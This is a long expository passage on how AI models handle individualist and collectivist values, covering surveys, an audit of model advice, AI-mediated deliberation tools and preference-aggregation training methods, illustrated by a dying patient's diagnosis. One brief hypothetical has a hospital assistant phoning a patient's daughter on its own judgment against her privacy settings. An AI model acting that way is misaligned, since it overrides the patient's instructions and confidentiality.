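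Suppose a developer shows raters four replies to the dying woman's question, and all four tell her the diagnosis, some more gently than others. Raters who wanted the assistant to suggest a family meeting cannot say so. They pick the gentlest reply, and the developer concludes that everyone favours telling her.

### What people want AI to be

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge, Hazel Markus (who co-wrote *Culture and the Self*) and colleagues asked people about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more likely to want AI that could exert influence of its own. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, which fits the theory that a person can draw on both independent and interdependent models of the self. The researchers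 ran only two surveys and describe the evidence as preliminary.

An AI system can often give people both control and connection. For example, an AI assistant in a hospital could ask about a patient's grandchildren and still obey her privacy settings. The two conflict when the assistant acts on its own, for instance by phoning her daughter because it judges that the patient should not be alone. People would disagree about whether that call was considerate or a breach of confidence.

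People in very different countries give similar answers to some governance questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs online discussions about AI with people around the world, starting with a pilot of 1,200 participants in 68 countries. According to its *2024* review, more than 75 per cent across countries preferred international coordination on AI to each nation acting alone, though this leaves open what governments should agree on. A similar share said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to prevent any single actor from dominating AI. Answers about preserving cultures differed more, by over 15 per cent between richer and poorer regions. One participant, who described their own culture as collectivist, feared that AI would "lead to a more individualistic world".

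Later rounds are less informative about culture. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 73 per cent would actively discourage children from becoming attached to AI. This figure combines all the countries, so most people in a particular country could still disagree. The project also recruits participants through an online research platform, according to its *Global Dialogues* page, and people who sign up for one are probably more comfortable with technology than their neighbours.

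### An audit of the advice that models give

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit by one independent researcher, is the most direct measurement of individualism in AI advice. The researcher gave three models ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a loveless marriage with young children, and a job abroad that would mean leaving ageing parents. The prompts represented users from ten countries and were written in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India."

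Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The researcher subtracted an anchor from each score, a number from the World Values Survey meant to represent opinion in the user's country. On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchor. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was widest on whether a woman should give up her career after marriage, at 1.85 points. The models were slightly more deferential than the anchor on whether to challenge a manager's bad decision.

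These numbers are only as good as the anchor, which has two serious problems.

First, several dilemmas appear to use the wrong survey question. The audit matches three of them, about defying parents, a manager and a doctor, to question 71, which it labels "authority". In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, question 71 is about confidence in the government. The audit matches the dilemma about a woman's career to question 75, which it labels "gender", but the World Values Survey (2023) file for Germany lists that question as confidence in universities. The printed anchors fit the survey's descriptions better than the audit's. On the "authority" scale, China is at the collectivist extreme and Mexico and Brazil are at or near the individualist one. This pattern looks much more like trust in government than obedience to parents.

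The two marriage dilemmas probably have the same fault. The audit uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the same wave of the survey, lists divorce as question 185. It found that Chinese respondents consider divorce less justifiable than Americans do, yet the audit's divorce anchors for China and the United States are almost identical, at 2.11 and 2.10. If the marriage dilemmas do have this fault, six of the ten anchors would be doubtful.

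The second problem is the scale. The audit states that it converted each country's average to a 1-to-5 scale using the two ends of the question's answer scale. But six of the ten countries have at least one anchor of exactly 1 or 5, which would mean that everyone interviewed there gave the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation set the lowest country average to 1 and the highest to 5. Suppose country averages on a four-point question run from 2.0 to 2.8. Using the ends of the answer scale, the lowest and highest countries would get about 2.3 and 3.4. Using the lowest and highest averages, they would get 1 and 5. An anchor of 3 would then mean halfway between those two countries, while a score of 3 for advice means balanced advice, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

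Setting the scores beside the anchors shows how much this matters.

*Advice scores and anchors, averaged from the audit's published figures (gaps may differ in the last digit because of rounding)*

| User's country | Advice score | Anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
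| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The audit's summary lists Nigeria and India as having the largest gaps, but in the audit's figures Russia and China have larger gaps than India. Advice to Indian users was almost exactly balanced between individualism and collectivism, and less individualist than advice to users in any other country, so India's gap comes almost entirely from its low anchor. Japan is the only country where the models seemed too collectivist, which the audit attributes to outdated stereotypes in their training data. Yet the models gave Japanese users about the same advice as Chinese users. Japan's gap has the opposite sign because its anchor makes it the most individualist of the ten countries, well ahead of the United States.

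Some of the findings do not depend on the anchors. All three models faced the same dilemmas and anchors, so errors in the anchors cannot explain why Gemini's advice scored more than 0.4 points lower than that of the other two. Average scores were above the neutral 3 for every country, though only slightly for India. One of the two scoring models also rated the emphasis on personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5.

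People need to check even those scores. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), they may share the leanings of the models they were judging, and their instructions told them which country the user came from. Nobody asked Nigerians where they would put the midpoint between duty to parents and following one's own path. The audit is decent evidence that these models favour personal choice, but 0.76 isn't a credible measure of the gap between the models and the people they advise, some of whom may ask for advice because they disagree with their neighbours.

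### American answers from Chinese models

Haslett and colleagues tested whether AI models take on the values of the country that built them, which would let users choose between an individualist assistant and a collectivist one. They tested ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, and ten from American companies. The models answered a 36-item questionnaire about moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They then compared each model's pattern of high and low ratings with those of Chinese and American respondents.

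All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, this lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese models were collectivist and American ones individualist. Haslett and colleagues point out that its only human comparison group was 30 Chinese students.

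But a model can answer like an American without being individualist. On the moral questionnaire, the resemblance came from items about care, meaning concern for other people's physical and emotional safety. Americans and the models rated these items very highly, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Without the items on loyalty and authority, which are the closest to collectivism, the models would have looked even more American. On the World Values Survey, the resemblance came mainly from questions about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits. A model could share the typical American view on all of these and still advise the dying woman to let her children handle everything.

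Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, since companies keep their training data secret. They suggest the dominance of English text online, the training of Chinese models on American models' output, and training methods that reward harmlessness. The lean is unlikely to be official policy, since the Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values.

### Whether the language of the prompt matters

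An assistant that became more collectivist in Chinese and more individualist in English might seem to serve both sets of users without a trade-off. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reported this pattern in OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE, which both gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and picked pairs of overlapping circles to represent closeness to family or colleagues. When the researchers asked GPT to choose an insurance slogan, it leaned towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*).

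Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, objected that seven tasks of 4 to 12 items each, tested on only two models, could not support such a general claim. They ran similar experiments, most with 30 to 60 items, on eight models and found no overall effect of language. GPT was sensitive to language in two of the four main experiments and ERNIE in one.

Sun and Wang's test has weaknesses too. They had to write their own test items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. They also made the models give reasons for their answers, which may have changed the answers. In the experiment on how people explain one another's behaviour, the prompts in both languages told the model to respond as an average Chinese person, which could easily mask any effect of language. The journal that had published the original study declined the critique on the grounds that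 it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave eight tasks to one American and one Chinese system at a time, 100 times in each language. In one task, the systems drew a landscape and the researchers counted the objects in it, because East Asians tend to include more background detail than North Americans. The American system drew more objects than the Chinese one, the reverse of the human pattern.

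Across the 18 measures in their summary, the effect of switching language matched the known difference between East Asians and North Americans on eight and contradicted it on seven, while switching made no clear difference on three. This is roughly the pattern to expect if language affects the output but does not bring a coherent culture with it. One result gives Lu and colleagues some support. The systems' explanations of why an employee kept arriving late emphasized individual causes more in English and collective causes more in Chinese. But most of the tasks, such as drawing a landscape, concern attention and emotion, and do not measure views on whether a daughter should obey her father.

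The April audit allows a cleaner comparison because it varied the language while keeping the stated country the same, so the anchor doesn't affect the result. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. Given that there were three comparisons, even the two apparent effects are borderline. Language therefore seems to change some models' answers on some tasks, but only slightly and in no consistent direction. A developer who wanted an assistant to be more family-centred in Hindi would have to build that in deliberately.

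### What ratings leave out

Most World Values Survey questions cover one thing at a time, so people can rate everything as important without giving anything up. Suppose two patients each rate truthfulness and family harmony 9 out of 10. One would let the hospital withhold her test results for a day so that her relatives could travel to her, while the other would let her son keep her results from her permanently. Their ratings are identical, but they would give up very different amounts of truthfulness for harmony. The choice between asking patients in advance and leaving the decision to families depends on how much patients would give up.

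Choices are more revealing. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey had to pick one reply and reject three. But the replies differed in wording and detail as well as in values, so a choice shows only which reply a participant preferred overall. Health economists come closer to measuring trade-offs with choice experiments, in which they vary one feature at a time. For the diagnosis case, they could vary how long the results are delayed, how much the patient hears and who is in the room, then calculate how many days of delay a person would accept to have her family beside her. This would quantify trade-offs that hospitals now guess at. The method would fail for respondents who reject every option in which the family does not decide, because their choices would give no exchange rate to calculate.

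Changing an assistant's manner to suit its audience does not reconcile the two sides. Suppose the mother uses the assistant in English, her children use it in Chinese, and it behaves as Lu and colleagues describe. It might talk to her about making her own choices and to them about protecting a parent. Each side would find it sympathetic, at least until they compared its answers, but it would still need a rule on whether to tell her what the scan found.

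## Experiments in which AI helps people find common ground

A hospital could try having the people who disagree about that rule work it out with an AI model as mediator. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known such mediator, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that free and fair discussion could lead people to agree.

### How the Habermas Machine works

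*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that acts like a mediator who meets each party separately. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
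3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts. It learned to do this from rankings by earlier participants.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few winning drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.
5. Each person privately criticises the draft that the group ranked highest. The models use the criticisms to write and select revised drafts, and the group votes again.
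6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If no draft does because the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories linking each pair.

Suppose five people are discussing the hospital's assistant. Under draft A, the assistant would answer the patient's questions, and under draft B, it would follow the family's wishes. Draft C says it should "be honest with patients and respect their families". Two people rank the drafts A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth puts C first. C then beats each of the others by three votes to two, although it doesn't specify what the assistant should do. If three people rank the drafts A, C, B and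 two rank them B, C, A, draft A wins and the minority gets nothing.

The developers could have used a different rule. With an earlier version of the system, they tried rules ranging from one that weighted everyone's preferences equally to one that counted only those of the most dissatisfied person.

### What the 2024 study found

All 5,734 participants lived in the United Kingdom, but only 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. They formed 75 groups, and one randomly chosen member of each group acted as the mediator, after receiving some training and being promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared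 with 105, though participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the summary at the front of the *Science* paper, they also rated the machine's statements as fairer, but the detailed results are more mixed. They thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view.

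Criticism improved the statements. Across three samples, participants chose the revised version over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred the revised version only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a separate test in which some of the later drafts ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller share of a group from the larger. If four people out of five agree that taxes are too high and one disagrees, the score is 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after people used the machine. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In the first sample, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.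 Scores did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, so exposure to other views was not enough. But opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the benefit may come from this form of mediation and not from AI in particular.

Minorities had more than proportional influence on the revised group statements, but participants' own views tended to move towards the majority. The researchers used a language model to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how far each side had moved the group statement towards its own position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and had 29 per cent of the influence on the first statements and 36 per cent on the revised ones. These estimates are rough, since an opinion's place on the line had a correlation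 of only 0.64 with its writer's own rating. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A defender of family authority who was in the minority could therefore find more of her concerns in the final statement even though fewer participants agreed with her than before.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but the researchers recruited only 200 people to match the British population. These 200 discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and the results were similar. The proportion who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

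### Larger groups and absent participants

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve wide participation, an equal say for everyone and careful discussion all at once. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* whether a system like theirs could ease this problem, but they report no new experiment.

To include more people, they suggest dividing 1,000 participants into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole group. They warn that seeking endorsement from so many people could produce short, bland statements.

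Whether participants are treated equally depends on the model that predicts their rankings. If its predictions are wrong for some participants, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, the drafts they would have liked may lose a simulated election that they never see. This is a serious concern for the diagnosis case because the model learned from British participants and could mispredict what someone from a very family-centred community would accept. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct any errors.

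The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If five people wrongly believe that bad news shortens patients' lives, it may produce a well-written statement that repeats their mistake. The 2026 paper suggests supplying balanced information or expert testimony, as citizens' assemblies do. This only helps if people take part, and Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

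*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions and ranks statements while the user is away. Opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview on the topic resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on one (0.649). In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison included only 33 opinions from fresh interviews, but it suggests that an agent may give the model's usual view when its user holds an unusual one.

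Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a shared statement. AI judges scored each statement on whether participants would recognise their views in it and whether a policymaker could act on it. No method scored best on both. This is weak evidence because the study used only ten discussions and no human judges. Still, it fits the worry that people may settle little by agreeing on the easiest statement.

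### The moral graph and generative social choice

Two other designs avoid asking everyone to endorse one text. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed the first, called a moral graph, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot asks a person how an AI model should respond in a situation, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. It keeps asking until it can describe what the person thinks is worth paying attention to in that situation, and records this as a value. Other participants then read about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If enough of them say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the situation.

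In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, about 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. A similar share thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest.

The method could remove some of the conflict in the diagnosis case, because participants consider one situation at a time. People on both sides might agree that sharing the burden is wiser in the first hour after a bad scan, and that speaking plainly is wiser once the mother wants to make a will. But they may disagree about which value is wiser exactly where Fan and Pellegrino do. A liberal may think a son who stops hiding diagnoses has grown wiser, while Fan may think he has abandoned his duty. The graph would then have arrows in both directions, and the larger group's judgement would count for more.

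Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, produces a set of statements rather than a single one. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with 20 people per statement. A language model looks for the statement that some group of 20 would support most strongly, judged by the group's least enthusiastic member. The procedure assigns those 20 people to that statement, then repeats the search with the other 80.

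The method mathematically guarantees that no 20 people will all be assigned statements they rate below a given level if there is another statement that all 20 would rate at or above it. For example, if 30 people would give full marks to "the family should decide", even if the other 70 detest it, at most 19 of the 30 can be assigned a statement they like less, so at least 11 must get one they rate just as highly. The guarantee assumes that the model finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings correctly, which real models do only approximately. Fish and colleagues tested the method on Americans' opinions about personalising chatbots, and 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements.

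A view held by fewer than 20 people has no such protection, and the organisers set that threshold by fixing the number of statements at five. The larger limitation is that the statements can conflict, so together they don't make a policy. When the mother asks about her scan, an assistant can't follow both "answer her" and "ask her son first".

### Endorsing a statement and accepting a policy

People can endorse the same statement but disagree about what follows from it. Suppose nine out of ten people endorse the statement that patients should hear the truth with care and with their families involved. Five of the nine say the assistant should answer when the mother types her question, and four say it should wait for her children's consent. The statement has 90 per cent support, but no instruction to the assistant has the support of more than six people, even if the tenth person joins the larger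 group.

This objection is weaker against the British study than it might seem, because the researchers also recorded whether people agreed with specific positions before and after the discussions. Agreement on those positions rose by 8 points, which vague wording in the group statements can't by itself explain. This rise is better evidence of common ground than the 56 per cent preference for the machine's statements, which shows only that people liked one text more than another.

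Even so, participants risked nothing by changing their answers, since no law changed as a result and nobody was bound by the statement they had endorsed. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with real political stakes, and that some might misreport their opinions to move the statement towards their own view. Relatives who expected the hospital to adopt the group's statement would have reason to exaggerate their opinions.

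### Whether a mediator should aim for consensus

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises concerns about using it to generate consensus, including what kind of agreement it produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, puts Volpe's objection more strongly, saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another, and that Habermas himself did not argue that discussion should be organised to reach consensus. A system that selects drafts by predicted approval can't distinguish between people who agree because they have heard good reasons and people who agree because a skilful draft avoids the point on which they differ.

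Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, also objects, in line with Mouffe's agonistic view, that the design puts too much weight on agreement. He adds that a language model generated the questions from human examples, and that the designers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. This precaution was sensible in an experiment, but it may have excluded some of the hardest disagreements.

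The best reply is that a mediator can also be asked to state a disagreement clearly. Tessler and colleagues count "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a form of common ground. Zaghouani would require every draft to include a line naming the remaining value conflicts. In the diagnosis case, the statement might read: "We agree that nobody should lie to the patient or leave her to hear bad news alone. We disagree about whether the assistant may answer her before her family consents." This would help a hospital board more than draft C, because the board could see which decision it still had to make.

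The reply answers much of Volpe's objection if developers require the line about disagreement. The Habermas Machine's ranking model was trained to predict which statements people prefer, so if people prefer pleasantly vague statements, it will rank those above drafts that spell out their conflict.

### Across the individualist–collectivist divide

No published experiment appears to have put committed individualists and collectivists in the same groups, had them use one of these systems, and reported how each side responded. The main tests took place within the United Kingdom or the United States. The Global Dialogues cover many more countries, but they survey opinion and do not ask mixed groups to agree on a common text.

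The nearest case grouped participants as Israelis and Palestinians, rather than by their views on the individual and the group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with about 138 people from civil-society groups between April and July 2024. Language models helped to draft joint statements, and the process favoured those with support on both sides. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with each of the final statements, which included demands to world leaders. This is impressive given the war in Gaza, but the participants were already working for peace.

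Reporting each side's support separately, as these experiments do, would be useful when rights and harmony conflict. In a group of 80 rights advocates and 20 family advocates, a statement could have 90 per cent support overall even if half the family advocates rejected it.

Tessler and colleagues write that they have no reason to think their results depend on anything distinctive about the United Kingdom. One possible reason is that their procedure is already individualist, since each person writes alone, every vote counts equally and nobody speaks for a family. Vertical collectivists, who accept the authority of elders, might not regard the result as binding. By Chenyang Li's standard, a mother and children who have only typed messages to a machine have hardly engaged with one another. But privacy could help, because a daughter can disagree with her father without embarrassing him in front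 of the others. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

Such an experiment should recruit people by their views on family authority rather than nationality, since values vary more within countries than between them. Groups with mixed views would write a rule for the hospital's assistant. The researchers would then ask each participant what the assistant should say to the dying woman under that rule, and whether they would accept it if she were their mother.

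## Experiments in training one model on several sets of values

Most developers train their models on people's choices between answers rather than asking people to write rules for an assistant. How much a minority's preferences influence the model then depends on how the training combines those choices.

### What pooling does to a divided population

Suppose raters compare two answers to the dying woman's question. Answer X tells her what the scan found, and answer Y suggests that she talk to her family first. Sixty per cent of the raters choose X nine times in ten, and the other 40 per cent choose Y nine times in ten. When the developer pools all the choices, X wins 58 per cent of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

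Ordinary preference training then fits rewards to this result. The usual formula sets the difference between two rewards to the logarithm of the odds, here ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 in favour of X. The majority's choices alone would have given about 2.2 in favour of X, and the minority's about 2.2 in favour of Y. Pooling them therefore produces a weak preference that no rater holds. The pooled figure would also be 58 per cent if every rater slightly preferred X, so the developer cannot tell from it whether raters are divided.

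The weak preference can become strong in the next stage, when the developer adjusts the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If the model started by giving X and Y equally often, the odds of X become e to the power of 0.32/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the model gives X 58 per cent of the time. At 0.1 it gives X about 96 per cent of the time, and at 0.05 almost always.

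*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, however small that majority is, so a tiny shift in opinion can completely flip its behaviour. The same happens under a newer method designed to find answers that no rival answer can beat in a vote.

### An answer that both groups can live with

Answer X is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, and Y is the reverse. A third answer, Z, tells the woman that the results are serious and offers to go through them immediately or with her family present.

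*Invented values of each answer to the two groups*

| Answer | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Z, if worth 0.5 to each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z, if worth 0.7 to each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If Z is worth 0.5 to each group, a developer who maximises the average, which is Harsanyi's sum with each group weighted by its size, picks X. A developer who protects the worst-off group, as Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, picks Z. If Z is worth 0.7, both developers pick it. The developer who averages switches to Z once it is worth more than 0.6, which is the majority's share of the population. If the majority were 90 per cent of the population, Z would have to be worth more than 0.9.

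Synthesis works here in the sense that one answer, Z, suits both ways of combining the groups' values. But the majority still gets 0.3 less from Z than from X, so Z is a compromise for them. Z is a Pareto improvement only over options that are worse for both groups, such as tossing a coin between X and Y.

Training may also fail to favour Z when it is worth 0.7, because comparisons record which answer a rater chose but not how much more the rater valued it. If raters pick their preferred answer nine times in ten however close the two are, X beats Z in 58 per cent of comparisons and training favours X. If raters instead choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally, as the standard formula assumes, Z beats X about 53 per cent of the time and training favours Z. Raters can choose Z only if it is among the replies they see, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey suggests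 that replies this varied are uncommon.

### Changing the model only when every score improves

A developer can instead keep a separate reward for each set of values. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that does this with little enough computation to train a model with 7 billion parameters on one graphics card.

For each answer the model generates, PAMA calculates how far the answer beats the model's usual score on each reward, counting any shortfall as zero. It then uses the smallest of these gains to train the model. Suppose an answer beats the usual score by 3 on a rights reward and by 1 on a harmony reward. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer, but only by as much as a gain of 1 would. An answer that gains 5 on rights and loses 1 on harmony has no effect, because the loss counts as a gain of zero.

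In the example, a model that gives X and Y equally often is worth 0.5 to each group. If Z is worth 0.7 to both, PAMA moves the model towards Z because both scores improve. But if the model starts out giving X nine times in ten, it is worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.1 to the minority. Moving to Z would lower the majority's score by 0.2, so PAMA does not move the model towards it. The starting model works like the fallback in a negotiation, so the group it already favours keeps its advantage.

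He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the model would improve every score. Formally, the scores' gradients (their slopes with respect to the model's parameters) have a weighted sum of zero for some set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. By their own definition, stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but does not ensure it, although they sometimes describe the result as a guarantee that no score can rise unless another falls. Even a guarantee of Pareto optimality would not help a developer choose between giving everyone X and giving everyone Y, because both are Pareto-optimal.

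In their experiments, He and Maghsudi tested milder conflicts than the one between rights and harmony. They trained small models to write film reviews that were both positive and long, and larger models to give long answers that were humorous or harmless. PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum, which in the humour test made the answers longer but hardly any funnier. Averaging can therefore leave one goal largely unmet when a better method would have achieved it without sacrificing the other. But a review can easily be both long and positive, so these results don't show that training can reconcile goals that exclude each other, such as telling a patient her diagnosis and withholding it.

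### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues propose that a model vary its answers so that each group's favourite appears roughly in proportion to the group's size. Their method doesn't require information about who belongs to which group. For each answer, the method finds the rival that the largest share of raters prefer to it. The share who prefer the original answer to that rival is an upper limit on the share who can rank it first. The model then gives answers in proportion to these limits. When X and Y are the only answers, the limits are 58 and 42 per cent, close to the true 60 and 40.

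Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share and always choose an answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote. They measured this trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With ordinary preference training, people preferred the recommended film to a random one 78 per cent of the time, but some groups' favourites were never recommended. The most proportional setting gave every group's favourite at least 49 per cent of its fair share, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60 per cent of the time. Between these two settings, fairer shares came with less popular recommendations.

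The results for language models are less clear. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on invented colour preferences showed the same trade-off, but even its most proportional version gave the worst-served group only 9 per cent of its share. In tests where the groups differed over the expertise or style of answers and GPT-4.1 judged them, the trade-off was small. Kim and colleagues attribute this largely to noise in the judging.

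An assistant can give answers in the proportions people prefer and still give many people the wrong answer. If 60 per cent of patients wanted X and 40 per cent wanted Y, as the raters did, an assistant that gave X to a random 60 per cent and Y to the rest would give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, the answer they wanted. Giving everyone X would satisfy 60 per cent. With random assignment, some patients who wanted the truth would not be told it, and others who wanted their families to handle everything would be told anyway.

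The method also doesn't guarantee any share of the model's responses to an answer that everyone ranks second. Suppose both groups rank Z second, and raters always choose the answer they rank higher. The model would then give X three-sevenths of the time, and Y and Z two-sevenths each. If Z is worth 0.7 to each group, this mixture is worth about 0.63 to the majority and 0.49 to the minority. Both groups would be better off if the model always gave Z.

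### Steering by community

An assistant that knew each patient's group could give X to one group and Y to the other, so every patient would receive an answer worth 1 to them. Developers can attempt this with separate reward models or with one model that adapts its behaviour to a stated community. Kim and colleagues point out that these methods generally rely on group labels, which often don't exist.

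Developers also have to find out what a community values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset for studying that problem, collected from more than 700 people with long-standing ties to China, Japan, South Korea or Singapore. Participants completed standard values questionnaires, then chose realistic situations they considered culturally important. For each situation, they ranked the values at stake and wrote the response they thought right.

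A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would put first in the situations only about 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. Some of the error may come from the AI model that matched the participants' own value labels to the questionnaire's categories. But priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices. An assistant set to "collectivist" for all Korean users would not adjust for these differences between topics.

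Community labels also hide differences between members. On one questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.31, almost as large as the 0.35 gap between cultures. AI simulations of people varied less than real people and matched adults under 45 better than older ones, so developers cannot safely use them to replace people missing from the data.

The choices used in ordinary preference training are also an imperfect measure of values. Yao and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another in an earlier dataset, using only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Just 11.4 per cent involved agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 per cent involved helpfulness. Some people may call a reply helpful because they share its values, so the 11.4 per cent figure probably understates the influence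 of values. Even so, a developer who trained a "family-centred" reward model on such choices might mostly teach it to recognise well-written answers.

Yao and colleagues also asked participants to answer twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so a developer has to decide which to use, and that decision again involves choosing between individualist and collectivist values. Training on personal answers treats a culture as the sum of its members' wishes, whereas using perceived expectations treats the community as having views of its own. Those perceived expectations may be outdated, since people may be slow to notice that their neighbours have changed their minds.

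### Choosing whose preferences to collect

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often let an AI model predict most of them and ask people for the rest. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide the questions among people. Their method scores how accurately the training data represent each person, then picks the question that would most raise a weighted total of these scores. One setting gives extra weight to a chosen group, and another to people the predictions currently represent badly.

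The researchers tested the method on simulated people, with enough questions to cover 20 per cent of the comparisons. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised that group's accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but used more than a third of the questions. When they also gave extra weight to badly represented people, the chosen group gained 3.7 to 4.1 points and average accuracy across everyone fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

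These differences almost disappeared once Ding and colleagues trained a model on the data. They compared four settings on two collections of invented people, and each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points between settings. The method as a whole still helped, achieving at least three-quarters of the average improvement that labelling every comparison correctly would have brought.

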